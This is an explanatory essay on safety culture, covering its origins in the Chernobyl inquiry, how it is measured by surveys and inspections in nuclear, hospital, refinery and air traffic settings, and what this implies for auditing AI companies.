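# Safety culture in AI companies and their openness to outside audit

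## What is safety culture, and what is an outside audit?

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, norms and practices that shape how an organisation's members deal with risk. The term originated in the nuclear industry, in the inquiry into the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and has since spread to aviation, rail and oil. More recently, people have begun to apply it to AI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In an outside audit, people independent of a company check its safety claims and practices against a stated standard. Such audits are one of the few ways outsiders can learn how a company handles risk when caution slows its work or costs it money.

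### How the term arose

On 26 April 1986 the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during an electrical test. Four months later Soviet experts explained the accident at a meeting in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), then spent about a week turning their account into the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The group blamed "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", which certain features of the reactor had made worse. The report uses the phrase "nuclear safety culture", in quotation marks, for something a plant should build up alongside reviewed procedures and "the necessary disciplinary measures". The idea was therefore closely tied at first to making operators follow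 the rules.

The group properly defined safety culture five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear plant safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance". This definition covers both structures and attitudes, and both managers and staff. It also requires attention in proportion to the danger, which is more practical than requiring unlimited attention to everything.

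INSAG's members doubted that a definition would change much by itself. They expected every manager who read it to reply, "But this is what we do already". They argued that attitudes, though intangible, have tangible effects, and they filled an appendix with questions to help find them. The questions cover whether the corporate board has expertise in nuclear safety, how often production requirements interfere with scheduled training, and whether managers use a safety-related delay in restarting a plant to show that safety comes first. The group offered these for self-examination and warned against using them as a yes/no checklist, since staff can follow good procedures mechanically and still miss a danger.

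After two Soviet committees re-examined the evidence on the accident, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) revised INSAG's view of who and what had failed. The operators had disabled an automatic shutdown that should have acted when both turbines stopped. In 1986 INSAG called this the "crucial violation of procedure", but by 1992 it had learned that normal procedures required operators to disable the shutdown at low power. It had also learned that a supposed ban on running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of thermal power did not exist at the time of the accident.

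The more serious discovery concerned the emergency rods, which operators drop into a reactor core to stop the reaction. At Chernobyl, rods dropped from the fully withdrawn position first pushed water out of the lower core, which briefly increased the reaction there. The last attempt to shut the reactor down may therefore have helped to destroy it. The flaw had been found at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, in 1983. The chief engineering organisation told plants with the same type of reactor that it intended to restrict the full withdrawal of rods, but it never did, and the matter lapsed. The Soviet experts in Vienna did not mention the flaw.

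INSAG still faulted the operators for starting the test at 200 megawatts when the plan called for 700, and for changing the procedure on the spot instead of stopping to think. But the IAEA says the revision shifted the emphasis from the operating staff to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems. INSAG now also found deficient safety culture among the designers and regulators, and described the regulator as too weak to counter the pressure for production. Anyone who studies an AI lab and asks only whether its engineers follow the rules would repeat the mistake of 1986. The inquiry should also cover the people who set the schedule and those who approve the design.

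### Definitions and levels

Nobody has settled on one definition since. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, lists several competing definitions, from "the way we do things around here" to a shared understanding of the world's hazards. The IAEA has itself broadened its wording from nuclear plants in the original to protection and safety in general in the 2016 version, which appears in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019).

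Under INSAG's definition, safety culture is a good thing that an organisation may lack, and the group wrote of a "lack of safety culture" at Chernobyl. Under the "way we do things" definition, every organisation has a safety culture, and some are bad. The second definition suits the study of AI labs better because researchers can use it to describe what a lab does about risk before judging it.

Edgar Schein, an American scholar of organisations, offered the most widely used account of what to look for in an organisation's culture. His *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* (1984) divides culture into three levels. His *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010) explains that "level" refers to how visible something is to an observer.

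The surface level of a culture consists of what Schein called artifacts, the things a visitor can see, hear or read. One artifact of an AI lab is the system card, a document it publishes with a new model to report how it tested the model and what it found. Artifacts are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a long system card might come from a careful company or from one with a good publications team.

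Stated values, the reasons people give for what they do, are the level below artifacts. A lab's safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold. These frameworks contain many stated values, and the one behind the policy itself is roughly that more dangerous models need stronger protection. Schein warned that stated values reflect what people would like their reasons to be, and often how they rationalise their behaviour.

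The deepest level consists of assumptions that members no longer notice. An assumption begins as a stated value. People act on it, the action solves their problem, and after enough successes they stop thinking of it as a choice. Such assumptions do not appear in a company's documents, so any example from an AI lab has to be a supposition. A plausible one is "if we wait, a less careful rival will get there first, so waiting makes nobody safer." Staff who had absorbed that belief would look puzzled at a colleague who proposed a six-month delay, rather than argue for the belief. Schein took this kind of reaction, in which the group refuses to discuss the matter or treats the person who raises it as ignorant or mad, as the sign of an assumption.

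Schein's advice for getting at this level, which nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* reproduces, is to look for places where practice and stated values conflict and then ask what drives the practice. Suppose a lab promises in its framework that test results will decide when a model is released, but it sets the launch date first and gives the testers whatever time remains. The schedule is better evidence than the framework of what the company assumes. The likely driver here is production pressure, the push from schedules, rivals and revenue to cut the time and money spent on safety.

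Schein thought that a culture needs a group with a shared history, and he expected very young companies, and those that keep losing their top executives, to have weak cultures. That caution applies to AI labs such as OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021. He also thought that one company could have several cultures, such as an engineering culture and a managerial one, and that they could conflict. If a lab's safety researchers and product managers have different training, bosses and measures of success, it may be a mistake to say the lab has a single safety culture.

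### The parts of a good safety culture

While Schein described culture in general, James Reason, a British psychologist who studied how organisations produce accidents, identified five parts of a good safety culture. The aim is an *informed* culture, in which the people who run a system know its real condition, including how near it has come to failing. They can know this only if staff tell them, so the organisation needs a *reporting* culture, where people admit errors and near misses. Few people will do so if they might lose their job, so Reason added a *just* culture, which lets people report honest errors without punishment but still penalises reckless conduct. In a *flexible* culture, the person who knows most about a problem can take over decisions from the most senior person when time is short. In a *learning* culture, the organisation draws the right conclusions from the reports and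 changes what it does.

INSAG's members had taken much the same position on punishment in 1991. They wanted managers to treat errors mainly as experience from which others could benefit, and to reserve discipline for repeated deficiency or gross negligence. They called this a delicate balance, because excessive sanctions teach people to hide their mistakes. The tone is noticeably less disciplinary than that of the group's first report.

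Reason put so much weight on reporting because well-defended systems rarely have accidents. When one barrier fails, another prevents harm, so managers have few accidents to learn from and can easily mistake their absence for safety. A breach that did no harm the first time may then come to seem acceptable, a process that sociologists call the normalisation of deviance. For example, a researcher at an AI lab might discover, a week after a launch, that her team ran a test for dangerous capabilities on an earlier version of the model, though no harm has followed. Whether she reports the mistake, and whether anyone then changes the procedure, reveals a good deal about the lab's safety culture. At Chernobyl, reporting had partly worked, since the plants had been told about the rod flaw, but no learning followed.

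Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what employees say about safety in their workplace at one time, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. For example, staff surveyed in the month of a launch might say they feel rushed. That answer is part of the climate, while the culture would explain why they expected to be rushed and why nobody thought of moving the date. Climate is easier to measure than culture and quicker to change. On Schein's account, a questionnaire cannot directly measure the deepest level of culture, because people cannot report assumptions they do not know they hold.

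### From training to release

The steps an AI lab takes before releasing a model help show where culture could make a difference. Procedures differ between labs and change often, but the usual sequence is roughly as follows.

Senior leaders first commit a large amount of computing power to a training run, knowing how big the run will be but only guessing what the model will be able to do. Lawmakers have the same problem, and some use the size of the run as a first filter. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act singles out models whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Researchers then train the model on a very large amount of text and other data, and train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Research managers make most of the decisions at this stage, as part of their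 ordinary work.

The model then goes through evaluations, which are tests of what it can do or tends to do. The lab's own staff run most of them, and the lab may also let outside assessors test the model before launch. The tests cover such things as skill at cyberattacks, deception, and the ability to spread copies of itself. The staff who run the tests, or an internal safety committee, compare the results with the safety framework and make a recommendation. The chief executive or a few other senior leaders usually decide whether to accept it, and the board of directors generally oversees the process without running it. If the leaders approve the release, the lab publishes a system card and releases the model, sometimes to a limited group of customers at first. The lab then watches for misuse and can tighten the restrictions or withdraw the model.

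Two features of this sequence matter for safety. The people who decide whether to release a model are also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position. Staff may also use a new model internally well before the public sees it, so a check just before release may come too late to prevent harm the model could do from inside the company.

### Evaluations and audits

Evaluations test AI models, but their results are often unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues, who reviewed proposals for international agreements on AI, describe evaluation as an immature science. Rewording a prompt can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can foresee every way a model might do harm. They also cite an argument by a researcher named Righetti that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because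 answering questions about biology is very different from helping a novice build a weapon. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models itself, has stated that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

An audit examines the company, including whether the lab tested the version of the model that it released, whether the testers had enough time, and whether any of them could have delayed the launch. It also covers whether the files that contain the model are secure against theft, whether the lab has done what its safety framework promised, and whether that promise was adequate. An auditor needs documents, interviews, access to the model, and a standard to judge the findings by. An auditor may repeat some of the lab's evaluations, but outsiders who spend a week testing a model and never learn what the company did with the results have carried out an outside evaluation,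 not an audit.

People use the words "audit" and "evaluation" loosely. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which very large training projects would undergo three kinds of audit, covering the models, the company's information security and its governance. The model audits are largely evaluations. An international network of government AI safety institutes would be in charge of the scheme and have the authority to pause development.

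Companies can also audit themselves. The 1991 IAEA report recommends that large organisations keep an independent internal unit to scrutinise safety practices and report to senior management, and calls it good practice to add experts from other functions or from outside the organisation. An internal auditor knows the company and can see nearly everything, but works for it and may share its assumptions. An outside auditor is more independent but usually has less access. Labs and assessors have tried to narrow that gap with embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a company for a period.

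INSAG's own history shows how much access matters. Its members in 1986 were independent, highly regarded experts, but they got important parts of their account wrong because they relied on what the Soviet side told them. They could not check whether the operating rules suited the reactor, or even whether some of those rules existed.

### Why culture and openness might be connected

The work of INSAG and Schein gives reasons to expect a company with a good safety culture to welcome outside auditors. INSAG listed "the invitation of external scrutiny" among the practices that foster the right attitude in staff, and treated managers' attitudes to audits as one sign of a plant's safety culture. Schein thought that a group needs an outsider to ask the right questions before it can see its own assumptions, which suggests that a company without outside scrutiny will go on overlooking what it takes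 for granted.

Neither argument is evidence that the connection exists. INSAG's list rests on the judgement of experienced people, and it includes openness in the definition of a good safety culture, so a lab that admits auditors would score better on culture by definition. A test of the connection would need a measure of culture that excludes openness. It would also have to account for other motives, since a careless company may invite auditors to improve its reputation and a careful one may turn them away to protect its secrets. A good culture could make a company more open to audits, or audits could improve its culture. Audits could also do damage. INSAG wanted reviews to avoid the appearance of a "punitive search for shortcomings", presumably because people who fear punishment stop talking.

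Chernobyl is weaker evidence for outside audits than it first appears. In 1992 the IAEA group wrote that an independent technical review would "surely" have exposed the reactor's design faults. That may be true, but the industry already knew about the most notorious fault three years before the accident, and nobody corrected it. The group's fuller claim was that review, together with a requirement for independent approval of changes to designs and procedures, would have done much to prevent the disaster. Requiring approval gives someone outside the project the power to reject changes, which an audit alone does not.

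## How is safety culture measured, and does it predict accidents?

Most attempts to measure safety culture start with a questionnaire about safety climate, although many researchers call the result a safety culture score. Researchers use interviews, observation and documents to help check whether the answers match how people work.

### From answers to a score

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes the whole procedure for a survey of American nuclear plants. Two of the researchers worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body.

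The researchers began with 110 statements taken from official guidance, published questionnaires and industry experts. One was that nuclear safety "takes priority over production goals" at the plant. Staff rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) or said they did not know. In the summer of 2010, the team invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to take part, and 48% responded. The team received 2,876 usable questionnaires from 63 sites, almost every nuclear power site in the country.

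The team then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding statements that people tend to answer alike. On a random half of the sample, they found nine groups of statements, which they gave names such as "management commitment to safety", "questioning attitude" and "training quality". They dropped 50 statements that were repetitive, confusing or unrelated to the rest, then checked on the other half of the sample that the grouping held for the remaining 60.

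The method sorts statements that go together into groups, but researchers decide what the groups mean. The nine groups overlapped heavily. The management commitment score had a correlation of 0.98 with the overall score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The survey may therefore have measured one general opinion of the plant's management more than nine separate things.

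Researchers then check reliability, usually with a figure called Cronbach's alpha. If a questionnaire has k statements, and the average correlation between any two of them is r, the standardised form of alpha is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Values above 0.7 usually count as acceptable, and the nuclear survey scored 0.98. Alpha rises with the number of statements, which makes that score less impressive. An average correlation of 0.45 gives an alpha of 0.98 with 60 statements but only 0.71 with three. A high alpha shows that the statements measure something consistently, but not that they measure safety, since 60 statements about whether staff like their boss might score just as high.

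Finally, the team averaged the answers at each plant. A plant's average is meaningful only if colleagues answer somewhat alike and plants differ from one another, and statistical tests confirmed both. But the published figures imply that differences between plants accounted for only about 6% of the variation in people's overall scores. The rest was between colleagues at the same plant. An average of about 46 answers per plant can still be fairly stable, but it is a poor guide to what any one employee thinks.

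### What an average hides

Researchers often check how far a group agrees with an index called r_wg. For a single question,

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

where s² is the variance of the group's answers, a measure of how widely they spread around the average. The other term, σ², is the variance to expect if people answered at random, with every option equally likely. On a scale with A points it equals (A² − 1)/12, which is 2 for a five-point scale.

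Suppose an AI lab asks its staff to rate the statement "Our safety testers get enough time before a launch" from 1 to 5. If everyone answers 3, s² is 0 and r_wg is 1, which is perfect agreement. If half answer 2 and half answer 4, the average is still 3, but every answer is one point away from it, so s² is 1 and r_wg is 0.5. The 2s might come from the safety testers and the 4s from product staff waiting for them to finish. In that case, a board that saw only the average would not learn that the testers thought they had too little time.

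The index alone would not show who disagreed with whom. If three quarters of the staff answered 3, an eighth answered 1 and an eighth answered 5, the average would again be 3 and r_wg would again be 0.5, but the staff would not be divided into camps. Researchers have to compare departments to tell these cases apart. In a small safety team, this may make individuals identifiable, so someone outside the company should hold the raw answers. A university usually does this in the air traffic surveys that Kirwan, Reader and colleagues describe in *Learning Curve* (2019).

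*Assessment of workplace safety climate among power sector employees* (Arooj, Majid and colleagues, 2022) found such a split between leaders and workers at power plants in Pakistan. The study used the Nordic Occupational Safety Climate Questionnaire, which has 50 items on a four-point scale, some worded negatively to slow down people who would otherwise agree with everything. On the items about whether workers put safety first and refuse to accept risks, the average at plants run by multinational companies was 2.95. Leaders there scored 3.15, which the questionnaire's guidelines class as fairly good, while workers scored 2.78, which is fairly low. Fewer than half of those who received the questionnaire returned it. The researchers suspected that fear of retaliation had kept some employees of local companies from answering, so the survey may have missed the people with the most to report.

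High agreement can mislead too. In the American nuclear survey, almost everyone agreed strongly with the statements about personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", and the average score was 6.54 out of 7. Answers this close together would give an r_wg of roughly 0.93, yet the average score was unrelated to most measures of plant performance. People readily endorse a duty that reflects well on them, so asking what happens to colleagues who raise concerns would probably reveal more.

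### Interviews, observation and documents

Morrow and colleagues warn that a survey alone is not a full assessment of safety culture, and that nobody has established a score that separates healthy cultures from unhealthy ones. In a fuller nuclear assessment, a team of specialists usually interviews staff at several levels, watches meetings and shift changes, and reads the plant's records, which might show how long a known fault stayed on the repair list and who agreed to leave it there. The team then looks for conflicts between these sources, as Schein recommended.

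The NRC also looks for signs of weak safety culture in its ordinary inspections. It strengthened this part of its oversight after the 2002 discovery of damage to the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, according to the NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*. When inspectors find a fault, such as a repair done without an approved work order, they can also record an underlying cause. The possible causes fall into three areas: human performance, how the plant finds and fixes problems, and the freedom of staff to raise concerns.

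In the first two areas, four or more findings with the same cause within 12 months suggest a pattern. If the NRC also doubts that the plant is doing enough about the pattern, it declares a "substantive cross-cutting issue". The NRC separately counts the safety concerns that workers bring to it directly. A sudden rise may mean staff no longer trust their managers to deal with problems.

Inspectors work from events and records, so staff cannot improve the result by giving favourable answers. But inspectors still have to judge what caused each fault, and they see only what they look for. The method also needs years of comparable records and a regulator with a right of entry.

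### When answers and practice disagree

*Patient Safety Culture in European Hospitals* (Granel-Giménez, Palmieri and colleagues, 2022) shows why it helps to combine methods. The study covered eight public hospitals in Croatia, Hungary, Spain and Sweden, and used questionnaires from 538 nurses, interviews with 24 nurses and 147 hours of ward observation. The questionnaire had 42 items on 12 subjects, including staffing, teamwork and the response to errors.

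The survey answers conflicted most clearly with the researchers' observations on staffing. On the surgical and medical wards, the researchers counted about five patients per nurse in Sweden, ten in Spain, ten to twelve in Hungary and ten to fifteen in Croatia. Yet Hungarian nurses gave the most favourable answers about staffing, and Croatian nurses were only slightly less positive than Swedish ones.

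The study's survey and interviews also conflicted on openness. In the survey, nurses in Croatia and Hungary were relatively positive about communication and about feedback on errors, but in interviews they described authoritarian supervisors and punishment for mistakes. One Croatian nurse said she could see problems on her unit and had to keep quiet about them. The survey did capture some of this, since respondents in every country except Sweden gave low scores to the way hospitals treated people who made errors.

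The researchers suggest that Croatian and Hungarian nurses had come to accept short staffing as normal. This is plausible because people judge their workplace against what they are used to. Staff at an AI lab who have never had more than two weeks to test a model might likewise rate two weeks as generous. But a patient count is also an imperfect measure of workload, and Swedish nurses complained of too many extra shifts. The study covered only two hospitals in each country, and supervisors handed out the questionnaires, which may have encouraged polite answers. It is good evidence that survey scores can differ from working conditions, but much weaker evidence about the four countries.

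### Do better scores go with fewer accidents?

In 2002 a review for the NRC noted that evidence of a link between safety culture and safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. Morrow and colleagues looked for such evidence at nuclear plants by comparing each plant's survey score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010, the year of the survey, and in 2011. The table gives the correlations for six of these measures. A negative figure means that plants with better scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks results that would be unlikely if there were no relationship.

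| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Impurities and corrosion products in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Safety concerns that staff took to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common, so the survey score accounts for about 14% of the differences between plants in emergency shutdowns in 2010 and about 7% in 2011. The nine group scores together accounted for 24% of the differences in 2010. But nine scores will fit 63 plants fairly well by chance, and the usual correction for this lowers the figure to 12%.

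The results for shutdowns, impurities and lost output are the most convincing, because these measures do not depend on anyone's opinion of the plant. The figure for safety concerns is less independent, since plant staff both answered the survey and raised the concerns. The team also calculated more than 200 correlations, so a few would have looked significant by chance. It called the findings exploratory and warned that they could not establish cause and effect. A well-funded plant, for example, might have both contented staff and reliable equipment.

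Most other research concerns injuries to workers. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of many earlier studies on the personal and organisational factors behind accidents. Workers' knowledge of safety and motivation to work safely had the strongest links with safe behaviour. The group's safety climate had the strongest link with accidents and injuries, with an average correlation of −0.39 across six studies, after a correction for imperfect questionnaires.

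This pattern suggests that climate affects accidents through behaviour. If workers expect a supervisor to thank them for stopping an unsafe job, more of them will stop it, and fewer people will get hurt. A five-year study by Neal and Griffin, which Morrow and colleagues summarise, found that climate predicted motivation, motivation influenced behaviour, and behaviour predicted accidents the following year. But climate did not directly predict the following year's accidents, perhaps because the effect weakens at each step.

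A better score on a safety questionnaire does not guarantee better behaviour. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* reports on manufacturing employees who answered the same questionnaire twice, a year apart, during a programme to improve safety. The size of the change in their scores did not necessarily match the change in their behaviour. Managers who present a rising score as proof that their company has become safer are therefore overstating the evidence.

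### Do accidents change the climate?

Many of the studies behind these averages compared workers' questionnaire answers with injuries that had already happened. A recent injury can make people think worse of their employer's attitude to safety, so the correlation might reflect the effect of accidents on safety climate rather than the reverse.

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) used the order of events to test whether safety climate affects injuries or injuries affect climate. The average correlation between injuries and a group's later safety climate was −0.29 across ten studies, while the correlation between climate and later injuries was −0.24 across 11 studies. The team described the difference as very small. The influence probably runs both ways, although measuring climate first does not rule out a common cause such as old machinery.

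A correlation of −0.24 is modest. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 workplaces with a worse climate than average would go on to have more injuries than average, compared with 50 if there were no relationship. That might justify a closer look at a workplace with poor scores, but it would be a weak basis for declaring one with good scores safe. Beus and colleagues also estimated that the true correlation ranged from −0.65 to 0.18 across settings, so in some workplaces a better climate might not go with fewer injuries.

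Workers' belief that management was committed to safety, one part of climate, predicted injuries more consistently. Stronger belief was followed by fewer injuries, with an average correlation of −0.30 and an estimated range that stayed below zero. Some questionnaires exaggerated the link between past injuries and climate because they included questions about how dangerous the job was. Such questions partly measure the work itself, since roofers have a riskier job than accountants whatever their managers think about safety. Researchers still disagree about which subjects belong in a climate questionnaire, and the questionnaires that Beus and colleagues examined had between three and 69 items.

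Injury counts may also be far too low. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses might go unreported, partly because workers feared discipline or the loss of a bonus. A company that punishes people for reporting injuries may therefore have a poor safety climate but few recorded injuries. If this is common, studies that rely on recorded injuries would understate the link between climate and injuries.

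Research suggests that a climate survey's power to predict accidents fades within months. Beus and colleagues found that climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted the injuries over a longer period. In *Safety assessments should be conducted at least every 3 months, study says*, the trade magazine Safety+Health described a later four-year study of 42 chemical manufacturing sites in a dozen countries. Climate scores predicted incidents best in the first month and less well in the second and third. The lead researcher, Mindy Bergman, said the scores had "basically no predictive power" from four months out.

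That is hard to reconcile with the American nuclear results, where scores from summer 2010 were still related to several measures of performance in 2011. Nuclear plants may change more slowly, or equipment faults may take longer to appear than injuries do. AI labs grow and reorganise quickly, so an annual survey could easily be out of date before anyone acted on it.

### Texas City and the problem of rare disasters

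None of these studies tested whether safety climate predicts catastrophes, which are too rare to provide enough data. Evidence about them comes mostly from investigations after the event. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) concluded that the lack of a strong nuclear safety culture was an important contributing factor. Griffin and Curcuruto, in their survey of safety climate research, note that reviews of major accidents consistently find failings in how management ran the organisation. But investigators who know that a disaster happened will look for failings, and they seldom examine similar companies that had the same failings but no disaster.

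The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery is a more useful case because managers had both injury figures and a study of the plant's culture beforehand. On 23 March 2005, while restarting a unit after maintenance, operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180.

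After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel to examine safety at its American refineries. The panel, led by former US Secretary of State James Baker, reported in January 2007. It criticised BP for treating falling injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. Those rates measured personal safety, which concerns events such as falls, cuts and vehicle accidents. The explosion was a failure of process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and releases of dangerous substances. A refinery can reduce its injury rate with handrails and better boots while its alarms and relief valves deteriorate.

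The American nuclear survey fits this distinction. Of its 11 performance measures, only the workplace accident rate had no significant link to the overall safety culture score in either year. *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) applied the same distinction to chemical processing by comparing safety climate with process safety incidents instead of ordinary injuries. Much safety climate research, however, tests surveys against injuries, so it offers only indirect support for using them to prevent disasters.

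Disasters are so rare that even a perfect count of past ones would reveal little about a company's risk. Suppose one refinery has a 1% chance of a major explosion each year and another has a 0.1% chance. The first is ten times as dangerous, but it still has a 90% chance of going a decade without an explosion, compared with 99% for the second. Because both would probably go a decade without one, managers could learn almost nothing from such a record about which refinery they run. Similarly, an AI lab's release of a dozen models without a catastrophe is little evidence of how safe the lab is.

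The culture study at Texas City gave a better warning than the injury rate. The plant's managers had hired consultants to survey and interview the workforce. In January 2005, two months before the explosion, the consultants reported that workers feared a catastrophe and said the company rewarded production and budget targets ahead of everything else. The warning did not prevent the explosion. One case also cannot prove that such studies predict disasters, and nobody knows how many similar warnings were not followed by one.

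High-hazard industries also count smaller failures that might come before a large one, such as emergency shutdowns or overdue inspections. An AI lab could count the times a model got around a security restriction or a team skipped a required test. These events happen often enough to show a trend, but many come to light only when staff report them. If a lab starts treating staff fairly when they admit mistakes, its count may rise even as it becomes safer.

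## Do measures built for countries and other industries hold inside an AI company?

Most of the evidence so far comes from nuclear plants, refineries, hospitals and building sites. AI labs do different work and hire different people, so the same score may mean something different at a lab than at a refinery. Some researchers also use measures of national culture to explain how organisations treat risk, and one could easily compare labs in San Francisco, London and Beijing by their countries' scores.

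### How Hofstede scored countries

The best-known measures of national culture come from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who worked for IBM. In the 1970s he analysed more than 100,000 questionnaires about values from the company's employees in 40 countries. He recalls in *The concept of culture* that he struggled for a long time to compare individual employees. He then averaged the answers within each country and compared the averages. Where the national averages on several questions rose and fell together, he combined those questions into a "dimension", a scale of roughly 0 to 100 on which each country has one score.

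Two of Hofstede's dimensions appear most often in safety research. Uncertainty avoidance measures how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity. It differs from risk avoidance, since someone who hates a vague job description may still enjoy riding a motorcycle. Hofstede calculated it from IBM staff's answers to three questions: whether company rules should ever be broken, how long they expected to stay, and how often they felt tense at work. Power distance measures how far people accept unequal power and avoid challenging superiors. One of its questions was how often employees were afraid to disagree with their managers.

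The questions were written for IBM in the 1960s and 1970s, and some would give odd results at an AI lab. For example, a lab's uncertainty avoidance score would fall if many of its staff expected to leave within a few years, regardless of how they felt about ambiguity.

Brendan McSweeney, a British management scholar, called Hofstede's model "a triumph of faith" in the title of a 2002 article. In *Dimensions do not exist*, Hofstede (2002) complained that McSweeney was mostly repeating old objections that surveys are a poor way to study culture, that one company's employees cannot represent a nation, and that the data were out of date. He replied that his samples only had to match one another, not represent whole nations, and that IBM's staff in different countries were unusually well matched.

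While teaching at a Swiss business school, he had also put some of the same questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries who worked for organisations other than IBM. The main differences between countries appeared again, although everyone answered in English. By 2001 he had counted more than 400 significant correlations between his scores and other data.

This is a good defence of the scores as descriptions of countries, but a much weaker one for using them to predict what happens inside one company. Hofstede himself wrote that economic, political or institutional factors often explain more than culture does. McSweeney's *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) cites Hofstede's own calculation that nationality accounted for only 4.2% of the variation in individual answers.

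To see how little that is, suppose one country's average is a standard deviation above the typical country's, and another's is equally far below. If answers followed a bell curve, a random person from the first country would outscore a random person from the second about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. As in the American nuclear survey, we can infer very little about any one member from a group's average.

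### Companies differ more in practices than in values

In the 1980s Hofstede and three colleagues asked whether organisations within a country differ in the same way as countries do. Their *Measuring organizational cultures* (1990) compared 20 organisational units in Denmark and the Netherlands. They expected the units to differ in values, but by Hofstede's account they found only weak differences in values and strong differences in what they called practices.

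Hofstede's explanation is that people learn their values as children and their practices at work. Values therefore change slowly and not according to plan, while managers can change practices if they pay enough attention. He thought IBM could function with staff whose values differed so much because they shared the same practices.

If staff at AI labs answer as people did in the American nuclear survey, almost all of them will say they care about safety, so a questionnaire that asks about this will barely distinguish one lab from another. It would be more useful to ask whether a bad test result delayed the last launch, or who had to sign off when a test was skipped.

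Schein's emphasis on unnoticed assumptions is consistent with Hofstede's result, because people learn those assumptions on the job too. But the result may not hold for AI labs, which may attract people by their values. Someone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe may apply to one lab and refuse to work at another. Hofstede's sample of twenty units in two small, similar countries is not enough to rule out larger value differences in an industry where people choose employers partly by their views on AI risk.

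### The air traffic studies

The most thorough attempt to connect national culture with safety culture comes from European air traffic control. In *Safety sans frontières* (2015), Reader, Noort and colleagues surveyed the organisations that run it in 17 countries, one per country. They collected 10,717 questionnaires between 2011 and 2013 and analysed the answers of 5,176 operational staff, such as controllers and their supervisors, and 1,230 managers.

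The questionnaire had 19 statements in six groups: management commitment, collaboration, incident reporting, communication, colleagues' commitment to safety, and support such as adequate staffing. One of the incident reporting statements was that people who report occurrences "are treated in a just and fair manner". The table shows the average scores for the incident reporting group. Higher scores are better.

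| Region | Operational staff | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Europe | 4.08 | 4.17 |
| Western Europe | 3.23 | 3.42 |
| Eastern Europe | 3.00 | 3.37 |
| Southern Europe | 2.26 | 3.55 |

Northern Europe scored best on almost everything and Southern Europe worst. But southern managers rated incident reporting higher than managers in the west or east did, while their own staff gave it the lowest score in the study. A survey of managers alone would have ranked the south second on incident reporting.

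The team then compared people's answers with Hofstede's scores for their countries. Staff in countries with higher uncertainty avoidance gave lower scores on all six groups of statements, with correlations from −0.27 for colleagues' commitment to −0.40 for incident reporting. Correlations with power distance were weaker, between −0.16 and −0.28. Reader and colleagues suggest that people who dislike uncertainty rely too heavily on established procedures and are reluctant to do things with unpredictable social consequences, such as admitting an error or criticising a manager.

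Noort, Reader and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between national culture and safety culture*, focused on uncertainty avoidance. They used answers from 13,616 air traffic staff in 21 countries and again found lower safety culture scores where uncertainty avoidance was higher. They worried that in benchmarking, where organisations compare scores to learn from the best, those in countries with high uncertainty avoidance would always come out near the bottom, so nobody would look to them for good ideas.

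The proposed SIGN score (safety culture against international group norms) corrects statistically for a country's uncertainty avoidance. If your organisation scores 3.4 where countries like yours usually score 3.0, and another scores 3.8 where 4.0 is usual, a simple adjustment of this kind would put yours 0.4 above expectations and the other 0.2 below. That might be a good reason to visit your organisation and see what it does.

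The adjustment is harder to defend when the score is meant to measure safety. It removes an error if people in some countries merely choose lower numbers on questionnaires, but if they are more afraid to report mistakes, it hides a greater danger to aircraft there. Noort and colleagues attribute the association to the influence of national culture on safety practices, so by their account the adjustment removes at least some real differences. A score that graded an AI lab against the norm for fast-growing technology companies would have the same problem, because a lab could beat a poor norm and still be unsafe.

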